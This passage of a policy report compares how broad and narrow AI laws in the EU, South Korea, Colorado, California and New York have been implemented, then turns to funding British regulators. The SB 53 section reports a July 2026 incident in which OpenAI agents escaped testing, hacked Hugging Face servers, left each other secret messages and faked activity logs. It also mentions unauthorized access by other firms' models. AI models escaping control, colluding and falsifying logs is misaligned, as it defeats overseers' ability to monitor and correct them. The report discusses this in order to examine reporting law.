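American state legislatures could supply enough cases, since their members introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. A researcher could record the harms, actors and functions that each bill covers, score its strictness separately, and track what happened to it. The most useful comparisons would be between bills that the same sponsor introduced in successive years under the same governor, with one subject added or removed and the duties unchanged. Simply counting which bills passed would be misleading, because sponsors often add subjects to bills that already seem likely to fail and drop them from bills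 that are close to passing.

Records of amendments would help show how adding subjects changes support for a bill. If members voted on a bill before and after an addition, a researcher could count how many changed sides and compare that number with the 100-seat example. Separate votes on parts of a bill, like the one on AIDA, are nearly as useful.

For Britain, the best evidence is in ministers' papers from early 2025, which would show whether they widened the bill to satisfy peers or to excuse a delay they already wanted. The National Archives normally opens such papers after 20 years. Ministers could provide a quicker test by publishing a bill on frontier safety alone. If it passed quickly, that would support the view that adding copyright had been the problem. If the bill stalled again, Washington and the ministers' own doubts would be better explanations.

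## How broad and narrow AI laws have fared once passed

Colorado enacted a broad AI law in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before any company had to comply. California's narrow law, SB 53, took effect three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The two cases suggest that narrow laws are much easier to put into practice. The EU's AI Act is a better test because it contains both kinds of rules, which have followed very different timetables.

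### The EU's two timetables

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. They include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses credit, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices. Their developers have to control risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. They also have to show that a system meets the rules before they sell it. A company that offers a chatbot mainly has to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Makers of most other software, such as spam filters, have almost no duties.

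These tiers depend on what a system is for, but the model behind a chatbot has no single purpose. This became a problem when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission proposed the Act. In 2023 negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states therefore agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Developers of these models have to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its developer must also test it for severe risks, reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These extra duties are close to what supporters of a narrow bill want in Britain.

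The model duties began on 2 August 2025, as planned. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start date for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

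One reason was that technical standards were late. The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms, requiring, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these terms into detailed specifications, and a company that followed them could presume it was complying. The Commission had asked for the specifications by April 2025, but the bodies missed that date. Many member states also missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission cited both problems when it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the final text aims to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with "acknowledged implementation challenges".

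In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk and the model duties. The Commission still let the model duties begin that August, so lobbying alone doesn't explain why only the high-risk duties were delayed.

Developers can show that they comply with the model chapter by following a code of practice, which was also late. It was due in May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission could still go ahead because its own AI Office would enforce the chapter and the code was a single document for a small number of companies. The high-risk rules, by contrast, needed authorities in 27 countries and standards for many kinds of systems.

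The evidence so far supports a narrow law, but the first part of the Act to apply, in February 2025, was a list of bans that bind a corner shop as much as OpenAI. While postponing the high-risk rules, legislators added a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Bans need no technical standard or paperwork before a sale, whereas the postponed duties required detailed technical evidence from a very large number of firms.

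The Omnibus did not weaken enforcement in every respect. It gave the AI Office a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and set fixed dates for the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to change the law a second time.

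### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The act, which combines support for industry with regulation, took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

The regulatory half began with light enforcement, however. The science ministry is suspending fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year in all but exceptional cases, according to the US International Trade Administration, which quotes the ministry's phrase "minimum regulation". Even after that, a company that fails to label AI-generated content can be fined at most 30 million won, or about $20,400, as The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reports. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is about fifty times as high.

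An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, accuses the government of neutralizing its own law, quoting ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry presents the period as time for companies to adapt. That may be partly true, since Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* found many implementation problems unsolved after nearly 13 months of preparation. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, the ministry also planned a task force to consider changes to the Act from February 2026. A company might reasonably wait to see which requirements survive before spending much on compliance.

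South Korea's Act uses computing power to pick out a small number of advanced models for extra safety duties. The suspension covers all administrative fines under the Act, so breaching these duties has carried no ordinary penalty. In the EU, the corresponding rules went ahead while the high-risk rules waited. Putting frontier rules into a broad law creates a risk that fines for breaching them will be suspended along with the rest. But the South Korean ministry is also responsible for building up the industry, so it has an obvious motive to go easy on companies and might have granted the same grace period under a separate frontier law.

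### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's 2024 Act was broad in a different way from the Korean one. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating unlawfully in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Many deployers would also have had to assess their systems' effects. The Act didn't deal with catastrophic risks or industrial policy.

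Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI Act while urging legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and the Act then faced a federal legal challenge and heavy industry criticism, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, before the Act had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

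The law that replaced the Colorado AI Act covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires documentation and disclosure and gives consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Although that title calls the new law narrower, another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), considers that it still applies broadly to AI used in such decisions, but with lighter duties. Legislators therefore seem to have reduced the law's strictness more than its scope.

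Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure duties by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Meanwhile, if a landlord in Denver rejects a tenant because of a screening program, the tenant has none of the protections that legislators approved in 2024.

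### What SB 53 requires

One of SB 53's two sets of duties applies to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers must publish a report when they release the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, and they must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. It has to explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and controls its own use of them. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. It chooses most of the framework's content, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it.

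These larger developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too soon, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may come to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. By this standard, SB 53 succeeds if the government learns things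 companies would otherwise have kept to themselves.

### SB 53's first year

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law should have brought this kind of event to light. Between 9 and 13 July the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says the law also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

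The cause is the definition of a critical safety incident, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines. The definition has four categories, and three apply only after somebody has suffered harm, such as an injury. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, but nobody was hurt.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A later investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that they had left each other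 secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The condition about catastrophic risk is still a serious obstacle, because people must judge what an incident means before they have the report that would help them do so.

SB 53's compute threshold may leave another gap. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that less capable models were also behaving dangerously, and that one non-frontier model had been involved in Anthropic's own incidents. She asked whether the threshold was too high, according to a transcript from CalMatters. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

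Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but there is no public count yet of the confidential risk summaries or incident reports the state has received. The state's annual reports, which have to cover only the incidents, are due to begin by January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

Enforcement of California's SB 53 has barely started. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and that OpenAI denied it. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. If SB 53 does not cover the hack, he may have to rely partly on other laws.

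Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the hack would have fallen under SB 1047, his stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California has responded quickly. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials for advice on on-site auditors, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. He had just signed separate laws on independent safety assessors and AI auditors.

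The recommendations came two months later. According to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state set baseline safety standards, order an emergency shutdown and limit AI that designs its own successors. The release says the standards would bind "all AI companies". If that includes companies other than frontier developers, California's narrow law would become considerably broader.

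These are still proposals, and most of them need new legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law was hard to update because officials can only recommend changes to its key definitions. The group thought this was acceptable in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year, but would not be in Congress. Westminster is more like Congress in this respect, so a British copy of SB 53 would need delegated powers to revise what counts as an incident.

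### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act has no operating record, because its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that delayed enforcement. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so that a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

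Hochul had complained that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill covered only frontier models. Like Colorado's governor, Hochul signed a law and then had it softened before it applied, so even a law with a narrow subject can be softened this way.

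New York also copied the definition of a critical safety incident, as did Illinois in its SB 315, so a hack like the one in July could go unreported under all three state laws. New York is better able to correct this because a new office within its Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is less certain how far those rules could widen a definition written into the Act.

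### Comparing the records

| Law, or part of one | Passed or signed | Start of main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | June 2024 | Planned for August 2026 and August 2027; now December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026, with fines generally suspended for at least a year |
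| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Planned for February 2026, then June 2026; never applied. Its replacement starts in January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 |

The narrow rules generally started applying to companies sooner, but New York's narrow law will take about a year to come into force, nearly as long as South Korea's very broad one.

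SB 53 could also take effect quickly because it required little that was new. Several leading developers had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, so they could comply largely by revising existing documents. A small employer in Colorado, by contrast, would have had to work out from scratch how to assess a hiring tool for discrimination. Developers could hardly have complied with SB 53 in three months if California had required outside audits and a working shutdown mechanism.

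Counting only from the date of signature also flatters California. The state argued about strictness before it passed SB 53, and the veto of SB 1047 delayed it by a year, whereas Colorado passed its stricter law first and argued afterwards. Measured from early 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047, California needed almost two years to get a mild frontier law into force, and Colorado will have needed a little under three for a mild law on automated decisions. California was still faster, but the gap is much smaller than when counted from signature, because SB 53 took effect three months after it was signed and Colorado's stricter law never took effect.

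The EU AI Act's chapter on models is the best example of timely frontier rules, and it may exist only because it was part of a broad bill. The Act was already well advanced when ChatGPT appeared, so negotiators could add a chapter without waiting for the Commission to draft a new law. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models. With any fourth country, they had the votes to block a separate law, but they accepted the chapter as part of a larger agreement that included much they wanted to keep. However, the dispute over models put the whole Act at risk in the last weeks of negotiation, and if the Commission had proposed a short law on models in early 2023, it might have won the same concessions.

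California's first annual report on critical safety incidents, due from January 2027, will be the first official account of what companies have reported under SB 53's incident rules. It would be most useful alongside EU figures, because both laws cover largely the same companies. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, developers are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, generally within five days. If the AI Office received a report on the July hack and California did not, the chapter on models in the EU's broad law would have worked better than California's narrow law at collecting incident reports, which is a narrow law's main task.

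The high-risk rules are due to take effect in December 2027. If the standards and national authorities are ready by then and the duties begin, the earlier delay will seem to have come from a lack of preparation, which British legislators could avoid by setting start dates only after the standards exist. If governments postpone the rules again even though the standards are finished, that would suggest they are unwilling to impose such duties on so many businesses.

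## Paying for regulators

In February 2024 the British government gave regulators £10 million to build up their AI skills. Split equally among the 13 or more regulators with AI in their remits, this would have been at most about £770,000 each, enough to pay for six specialists for a year at £120,000 per specialist.

Supporters of a broad package want far more funding for regulators, and some want the AI bill to guarantee it. Whether the bill has to provide for the funding depends mostly on who pays. Ministers can increase a taxpayer-funded grant in a Budget, but they need an Act of Parliament to charge AI companies.

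### What the regulators have now

The £10 million was for research and practical tools, such as software for examining AI systems, according to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. AISI had already received £100 million. Tech Monitor reported that the Commons science committee later called the regulators' money "clearly insufficient" and wanted the next government to agree a larger sum with the regulators.

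The government has given AISI a regular budget, and since increased it, without an AI bill. DSIT (2025), then the science department, planned to spend £66 million on AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". The 2025 Spending Review provided the £240 million for those four years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government added another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If ministers spread that evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year.

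Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the extra money was part of a Budget package worth more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. Under the heading of AI security, the Treasury listed investments in biosecurity, AISI and two cyber defence projects, but no grants to the regulators that deal with discrimination or privacy.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain, has fared much worse. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The commission expected only a small cost-of-living increase for the coming year.

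Stephenson described the freeze as a 35% cut. If that is right, the EHRC would need about £26.3 million to buy what £17.1 million bought in 2012. The shortfall of £9.2 million a year is nearly as large as the whole 2024 grant to regulators. The EHRC has also taken on new work since 2012, including gender pay gap reporting.

The other two regulators at the hearing were less worried. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said it employed around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and had the resources to keep up with AI. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said his office could "always use more to do more" but worked within the budget it had.

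Ofcom charges the industries it regulates, the ICO collects an annual fee from organizations that handle personal data, and the EHRC relies on a government grant. Only the EHRC is short of money. Three cases are too few to prove that grants are to blame, and officials who want good relations with ministers may not complain about funding in public. But the EHRC also enforces the law against public bodies, which gives ministers less reason to fund it generously.

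The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before the 2025 Spending Review. Stephenson told the committee that this "did not happen for us".

### What more money would buy

The EHRC can already demand evidence from an organization whose software appears to discriminate and examine the data behind it. Stephenson said the problem was capacity more than powers. To test a recruitment tool, for example, a regulator might submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity and compare the scores. It would need engineers to design the test, computing time to run it, and lawyers if the company refused to cooperate.

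Court cases are a large expense too. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software, which was worse at recognizing black faces, did not recognize him. Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded the case without the commission's help. Money for litigation therefore helps people who already have clear legal rights but no practical way to enforce them.

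If the EHRC had a bigger budget, Stephenson would also have it look at fields with weak regulation, such as social security and criminal justice, and help other regulators understand equality law. It could do both without new legislation.

Even Ofcom would need more staff to investigate on a large scale. Breeze estimated that the Online Safety Act covers about 150,000 services. If Ofcom's two groups of experts do not overlap, it has about one expert for every 940 services, and these experts also work on broadcasting and telecoms. Ofcom has to choose its cases, and it may take a long time to start investigating a small service that causes serious harm.

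AISI has a yearly budget more than three times the EHRC's, which pays for tests of advanced models. DSIT says AISI has tested over 30 of them. But this work on frontier models would not help a job applicant find out whether a recruitment tool had treated them unfairly.

AI is making some of this work cheaper. When the EHRC received more than 50,000 responses to a consultation, its staff used AI to group them by theme and then reviewed the results. Stephenson said that without AI the work would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds. AI helps more with paperwork than with disputed cases, where a court will expect a person to explain the evidence.

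However, more funding does not give a regulator more legal powers. None of the three regulators can refuse approval for a new AI product. Organizations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm confirmed that it has no veto. Doubling AISI's budget would let it test more models, but only those that companies choose to share.

Nobody has published a reliable total for what British regulators need to oversee AI. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with other fields where safety matters. It found that regulating civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, roads or railways typically costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and expected AI to cost a similar amount whether one regulator did the work or many shared it. The comparison is rough, because an aviation regulator inspects a known set of aircraft and airlines, whereas almost any business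 can use AI.

### Taxes, fees and fines

General taxation is the simplest source of funding. It suits work that benefits the public and has no obvious customer, such as studying how AI affects disabled people. Ministers can start a grant quickly, but they can also freeze it, as the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has found.

A regulator can instead charge for approving products. The UK's medicines regulator gets much of its income this way. The human rights committee's proposal for approval of high-risk AI systems would allow similar fees. If each review cost £30,000 and companies submitted 1,000 systems a year, a fee that covered the cost would raise £30 million. A large bank could easily pay £30,000, but a start-up with a new tool for schools might struggle, especially if every major update needed another review. The fees would also leave much of the regulator's job unfunded,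 including action against companies that ignore the approval rules and so pay no fee.

A levy spreads the cost across regulated firms, whether or not they request anything from the regulator. Ofcom's online safety fees apply to companies with at least £250 million in worldwide revenue from the services covered, but exempt those that earn less than £10 million of it in the UK. Ofcom sets the rate to recover its costs, and initially estimated that it would be about 0.02% to 0.03% of the worldwide revenue from those services. Companies below either threshold still have duties under the Online Safety Act, and the fee-paying companies cover the cost of supervising them.

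Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first year of charges began in April 2026. In the meantime, Ofcom paid for its work under the Act out of its income from radio spectrum licences, and it can recover that money later from the online companies. A new AI regulator funded by a levy would probably also need public money at the start, even if the bill included a complete charging scheme.

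The EU also charges the largest online platforms and search engines under its Digital Services Act. The European Commission bases each fee on the number of users but caps it at 0.05% of the company's worldwide profit for the previous year. Meta complained that a platform with a huge audience could pay nothing if it made a loss, leaving profitable companies to cover the difference. The same cap would be a serious flaw in a levy on AI developers, some of which spend more on computing than they earn.

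Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court over the fee. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions rather than in a delegated act, a more formal kind of secondary legislation. The court did not overturn the principle of a levy, and it kept the fees in effect for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the procedure. British drafters could avoid the same problem by stating in the Act who decides the formula and by what kind of regulation.

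New York's amended RAISE Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services recover the costs of its new AI office from large frontier developers in proportionate shares. The department already charges banks and insurers for supervising them. The Act's duties have not yet begun, so it is too early to tell whether developers will dispute the charges.

A levy can cover small organizations as well as big companies. The ICO charges most organizations that handle personal data between £52 and £3,763 a year, depending mainly on their size. A broad AI bill could fund its regulator through a small addition to that fee, since many businesses that use AI already pay it. But a garage that pays the fee because it keeps customers' addresses in a database would then help fund AI regulation even if it uses no AI.

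Fines are a poor main source of income for a regulator. A regulator that depended on them would have a reason to look for violations that bring in large fines instead of dangerous ones, and it would run short of money whenever companies obeyed the law. British regulators generally have to pass their fines to the Treasury, but the Information Commissioner's Office may keep up to £7.5 million a year to cover agreed litigation costs. A limited exception like this lets a regulator take on a company with expensive lawyers without making its staff's salaries depend on winning.

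A regulator can also charge a company for the cost of investigating it. Malcolm told the committee that the Data (Use and Access) Act would let the ICO require a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense. This power is useful to a regulator with too few engineers, although its staff still need to understand the report.

### A shared pool of experts

Thirteen regulators do not each need a full AI laboratory. If each hired five specialists, they would need 65 people, many of whom would have little to do in a quiet month. A central team of 30 might handle the same cases by moving between regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought smaller regulators would gain most from this, because the larger digital ones already have teams and could help train the rest.

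The Tony Blair Institute proposed building part of such a pool around AISI, whose testing tools and access to models could help other regulators. It also wanted AISI to have a mandate to share relevant information with them while protecting trade secrets. That mandate would probably belong in a bill, because a company that shows AISI a model in confidence may object if AISI passes its data to the ICO.

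Sharing a pool of staff saves money, but regulators may have to wait for help. Suppose Ofcom wants help with a chatbot that is harming children in the same week that the medicines regulator finds a fault in diagnostic software. Someone has to decide which goes first, and the regulator that has to wait will still be legally responsible for its own case. Breeze also warned that the digital regulators' existing forum gets harder to coordinate as more members join, and it does not give them a single budget.

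### Why a levy needs an Act

The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids the government to raise money without Parliament's consent. After the First World War, the government tried to collect twopence a gallon that a dairy company had agreed to pay as a condition of a licence to buy milk. In the early 1920s the courts ruled that the government could not collect the money because no Act authorized the charge. For the same reason, a minister today could not collect a similar levy from OpenAI without an Act, even if the company agreed to pay it.

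Grants are easier because Parliament approves government spending every year, and regulators like the EHRC already have legal functions to spend the money on. A larger grant only needs a larger figure in the annual estimates. However, under a 1932 understanding between the Treasury and MPs, ministers should obtain specific legislation for a new function that will continue for years. AISI has nevertheless operated without its own Act since 2023.

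A bill that involves money needs extra approval in the House of Commons. A money resolution authorizes public spending under the bill, such as the cost of setting up a new regulator. A ways and means resolution authorizes charges on people or companies, and a levy normally counts as such a charge. A fee that only covers the cost of a service to the person paying often doesn't need a ways and means resolution. Only a minister can propose these resolutions, and MPs usually vote on them straight after second reading.

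This gives the government an effective veto over bills from backbenchers. In 2017 MPs gave a second reading to a bill by the Labour MP Afzal Khan on parliamentary constituencies, but ministers would not propose a money resolution. The bill's committee met repeatedly but could not go through its clauses. A backbencher's AI bill that created a well-funded regulator could be blocked in the same way, however many MPs supported it.

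The House of Lords has even less power over money. When peers tried to add copyright duties to the data bill in May 2025, the government had the Commons reject one version on the grounds that it would involve public spending, which is for the Commons to decide. Peers who want more money for regulators may do better to press for a duty to report on regulators' resources, which would cost very little and so be harder to reject on those grounds.

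The charge does not have to be in a bill about AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators recover their costs from the organizations they oversee. If the government's amendment makes some AI developers critical suppliers, those developers could have to pay for part of their supervision under a cyber security law. But that money would fund work on network security and would not help the EHRC.

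### A levy on five firms

Suppose Parliament creates a frontier regulator that costs £50 million a year and covers the cost by charging five developers in proportion to their UK revenue. Together they earn £4 billion in the UK, so each pays 1.25% of its UK revenue. The last two columns show what would happen if the largest firm left the British market, or if the law capped any one firm's charge at 30% of the total.

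| Firm | UK revenue | Share of the levy | Payment | Payment if A leaves | Payment with a 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £2,000m | 50% | £25m | – | £15m |
| B | £1,000m | 25% | £12.5m | £25m | £15m |
| C | £600m | 15% | £7.5m | £15m | £12m |
| D | £300m | 7.5% | £3.75m | £7.5m | £6m |
| E | £100m | 2.5% | £1.25m | £2.5m | £2m |

If firm A leaves, every other firm's fee doubles, although their models are no more dangerous. If the law instead fixes the rate at 1.25%, their fees stay the same but the regulator loses half its income. Its fixed costs hardly fall, because it still needs a laboratory and a legal team for the remaining four firms.

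A cap on each firm's share makes the regulator less dependent on A, but moves costs to smaller companies. Under the cap, A would pay 0.75% of its revenue and E would pay 2%. A reserve would help without moving costs to smaller companies. If the regulator had saved one year's costs, it could cover the £25 million gap for two years while Parliament changed the formula or ministers found a grant.

Firms would also argue about what counts as UK revenue. One company may sell little except access to its models, while another adds AI to a search engine and office software that it already offered. If A persuaded the regulator that only half of its £2 billion came from AI, its payment would fall from £25 million to about £16.7 million, and the other four would make up the difference. Ofcom's much lower rate gives companies less reason to dispute such definitions. A levy on a handful of AI developers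 would have a narrower base, so each decision about revenue would have a larger effect on what firms pay.

### Capture, cuts and duties without means

People who distrust a levy fear capture, which happens when a regulator starts to serve the firms it is supposed to control. In the example, A pays half the regulator's budget and could threaten to leave the country, so the staff might hesitate to block A's next model.

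Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has accepted target times for its reviews in return. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than other drugs. The FDA disputed the paper's data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the pressure to meet deadlines, and a levy could avoid that by promising the payers nothing in return. The fees also come up for renewal every five years after talks with the industry, which gives companies a regular chance to bargain. Setting a levy by a permanent formula in an Act would give them fewer such chances.

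Voluntary contributions are riskier than a compulsory levy, because the donor can stop giving. The October 2026 package included £100 million of public money for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury said OpenAI and Anthropic would also give the lab up to £200 million in model credits. The lab is not a regulator, and free use of the best models may help it detect dangerous viruses. But the government should not fund a frontier AI regulator that way, because the regulator would rely on gifts from companies it might have to fine.

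Tax funding does not remove a regulator's dependence on companies. Taxpayers fund AISI, but a developer that dislikes its findings can still refuse it access to models, which puts more pressure on it than withholding a share of a levy would. A legal right of access would therefore increase AISI's independence more than changing who funds it.

MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign, called for an adequately funded AI watchdog that was independent of both government and industry. Nearly all the money has to come from government or industry, but Parliament can change who decides the amount. A committee chaired by the Speaker of the House of Commons examines the Electoral Commission's budget, so that ministers do not control the finances of a body that oversees their own elections.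 The same arrangement would suit an AI regulator with powers over government departments, but it would need an Act.

Cuts are a greater risk for regulators funded by grants than for those funded by levies, as the EHRC's record shows, but a levy can also lose value. Ministers left the ICO's fees at their 2018 level until 2025, then raised them by nearly 30%. Ofcom's formula is safer because its charges follow its costs. AISI's budget rose without legal protection because ministers wanted it to. Protection matters most for regulators whose work ministers dislike or have lost interest in.

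The last fear is that Parliament will give regulators new duties without the means to carry them out. The EHRC raised this in 2023, when the previous government asked regulators to apply five principles to AI. It said it would need more resources to do so, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond*. Computer Weekly reported that the EHRC also warned the scheme would fail if regulators lacked proper funding. The EHRC's own funding was still £17.1 million three years later.

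A money resolution would not have prevented this, because it permits spending without requiring it. A clause promising "adequate" funds would be hard to enforce, since a court would be reluctant to tell the Treasury how much a regulator needs. A more practical rule would start each new duty only after ministers had published its cost and shown where the money would come from. The risk is that a minister who disliked a duty could delay it by never finding the money.

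### When the money has to be in the bill

The case for putting funding in an AI bill is strongest when the bill creates a new frontier regulator and Parliament wants developers to pay for it. A levy needs a statute, and adding it later would mean another bill. The case is much weaker for the EHRC, which needs perhaps £9 million a year to recover its lost spending power. The Chancellor could provide that in the next Budget, and a levy on AI developers would be an odd way to fund a body that also deals with pay gaps and disabled access. The government could therefore meet the Tony Blair Institute's condition for a narrow bill, which is more money for existing regulators in the Budget, without lengthening the bill.

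Publishing the costs would help to test this. At the February hearing the committee's then chair, Lord Alton, asked Stephenson to write to say what more the EHRC could do and what it would cost. Ministers could ask the other regulators for the same figures and publish them before MPs vote on any AI bill. If the next spending review then met most of those costs, supporters of a broad bill would have little reason to insist on a funding clause. But if ministers accepted the figures and still left the EHRC's budget frozen, MPs could place very little trust in a promise of money outside the bill, and would have good reason to want a levy or a budget set by Parliament before they voted for new duties.

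Ofcom's accounts for 2026/27 will be the first to cover a full year of its online safety fees. They should show how much it collected, how much the largest companies paid, and whether disputes over revenue caused a shortfall. New York will offer a closer comparison for a British frontier levy because so few developers will share the cost.

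## Rules for government's own use of AI

Benefit claimants depend on the law more than a company's customers or job applicants do, because they cannot go elsewhere. A job applicant who distrusts one employer's software can apply to another, but someone who needs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can claim it only from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which can also stop the payment, demand money back and prosecute.

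If ministers included government in an AI bill, they would be regulating their own departments. Those departments would have to pay to test benefits software, and the results might embarrass ministers. That gives ministers a reason to leave government out, as Canada's AIDA did with federal institutions. However, public bodies already answer to law that does not apply to companies. A court can overturn a council's decision for being irrational, for example, but not a supermarket's. Including government in an AI bill would be worthwhile only if the bill added something to this law.

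### A small model in a council office

Suppose a council trains a simple statistical model on 200,000 past housing benefit claims, using 40 facts about each. Training takes roughly 3 billion calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about three quadrillion times higher.

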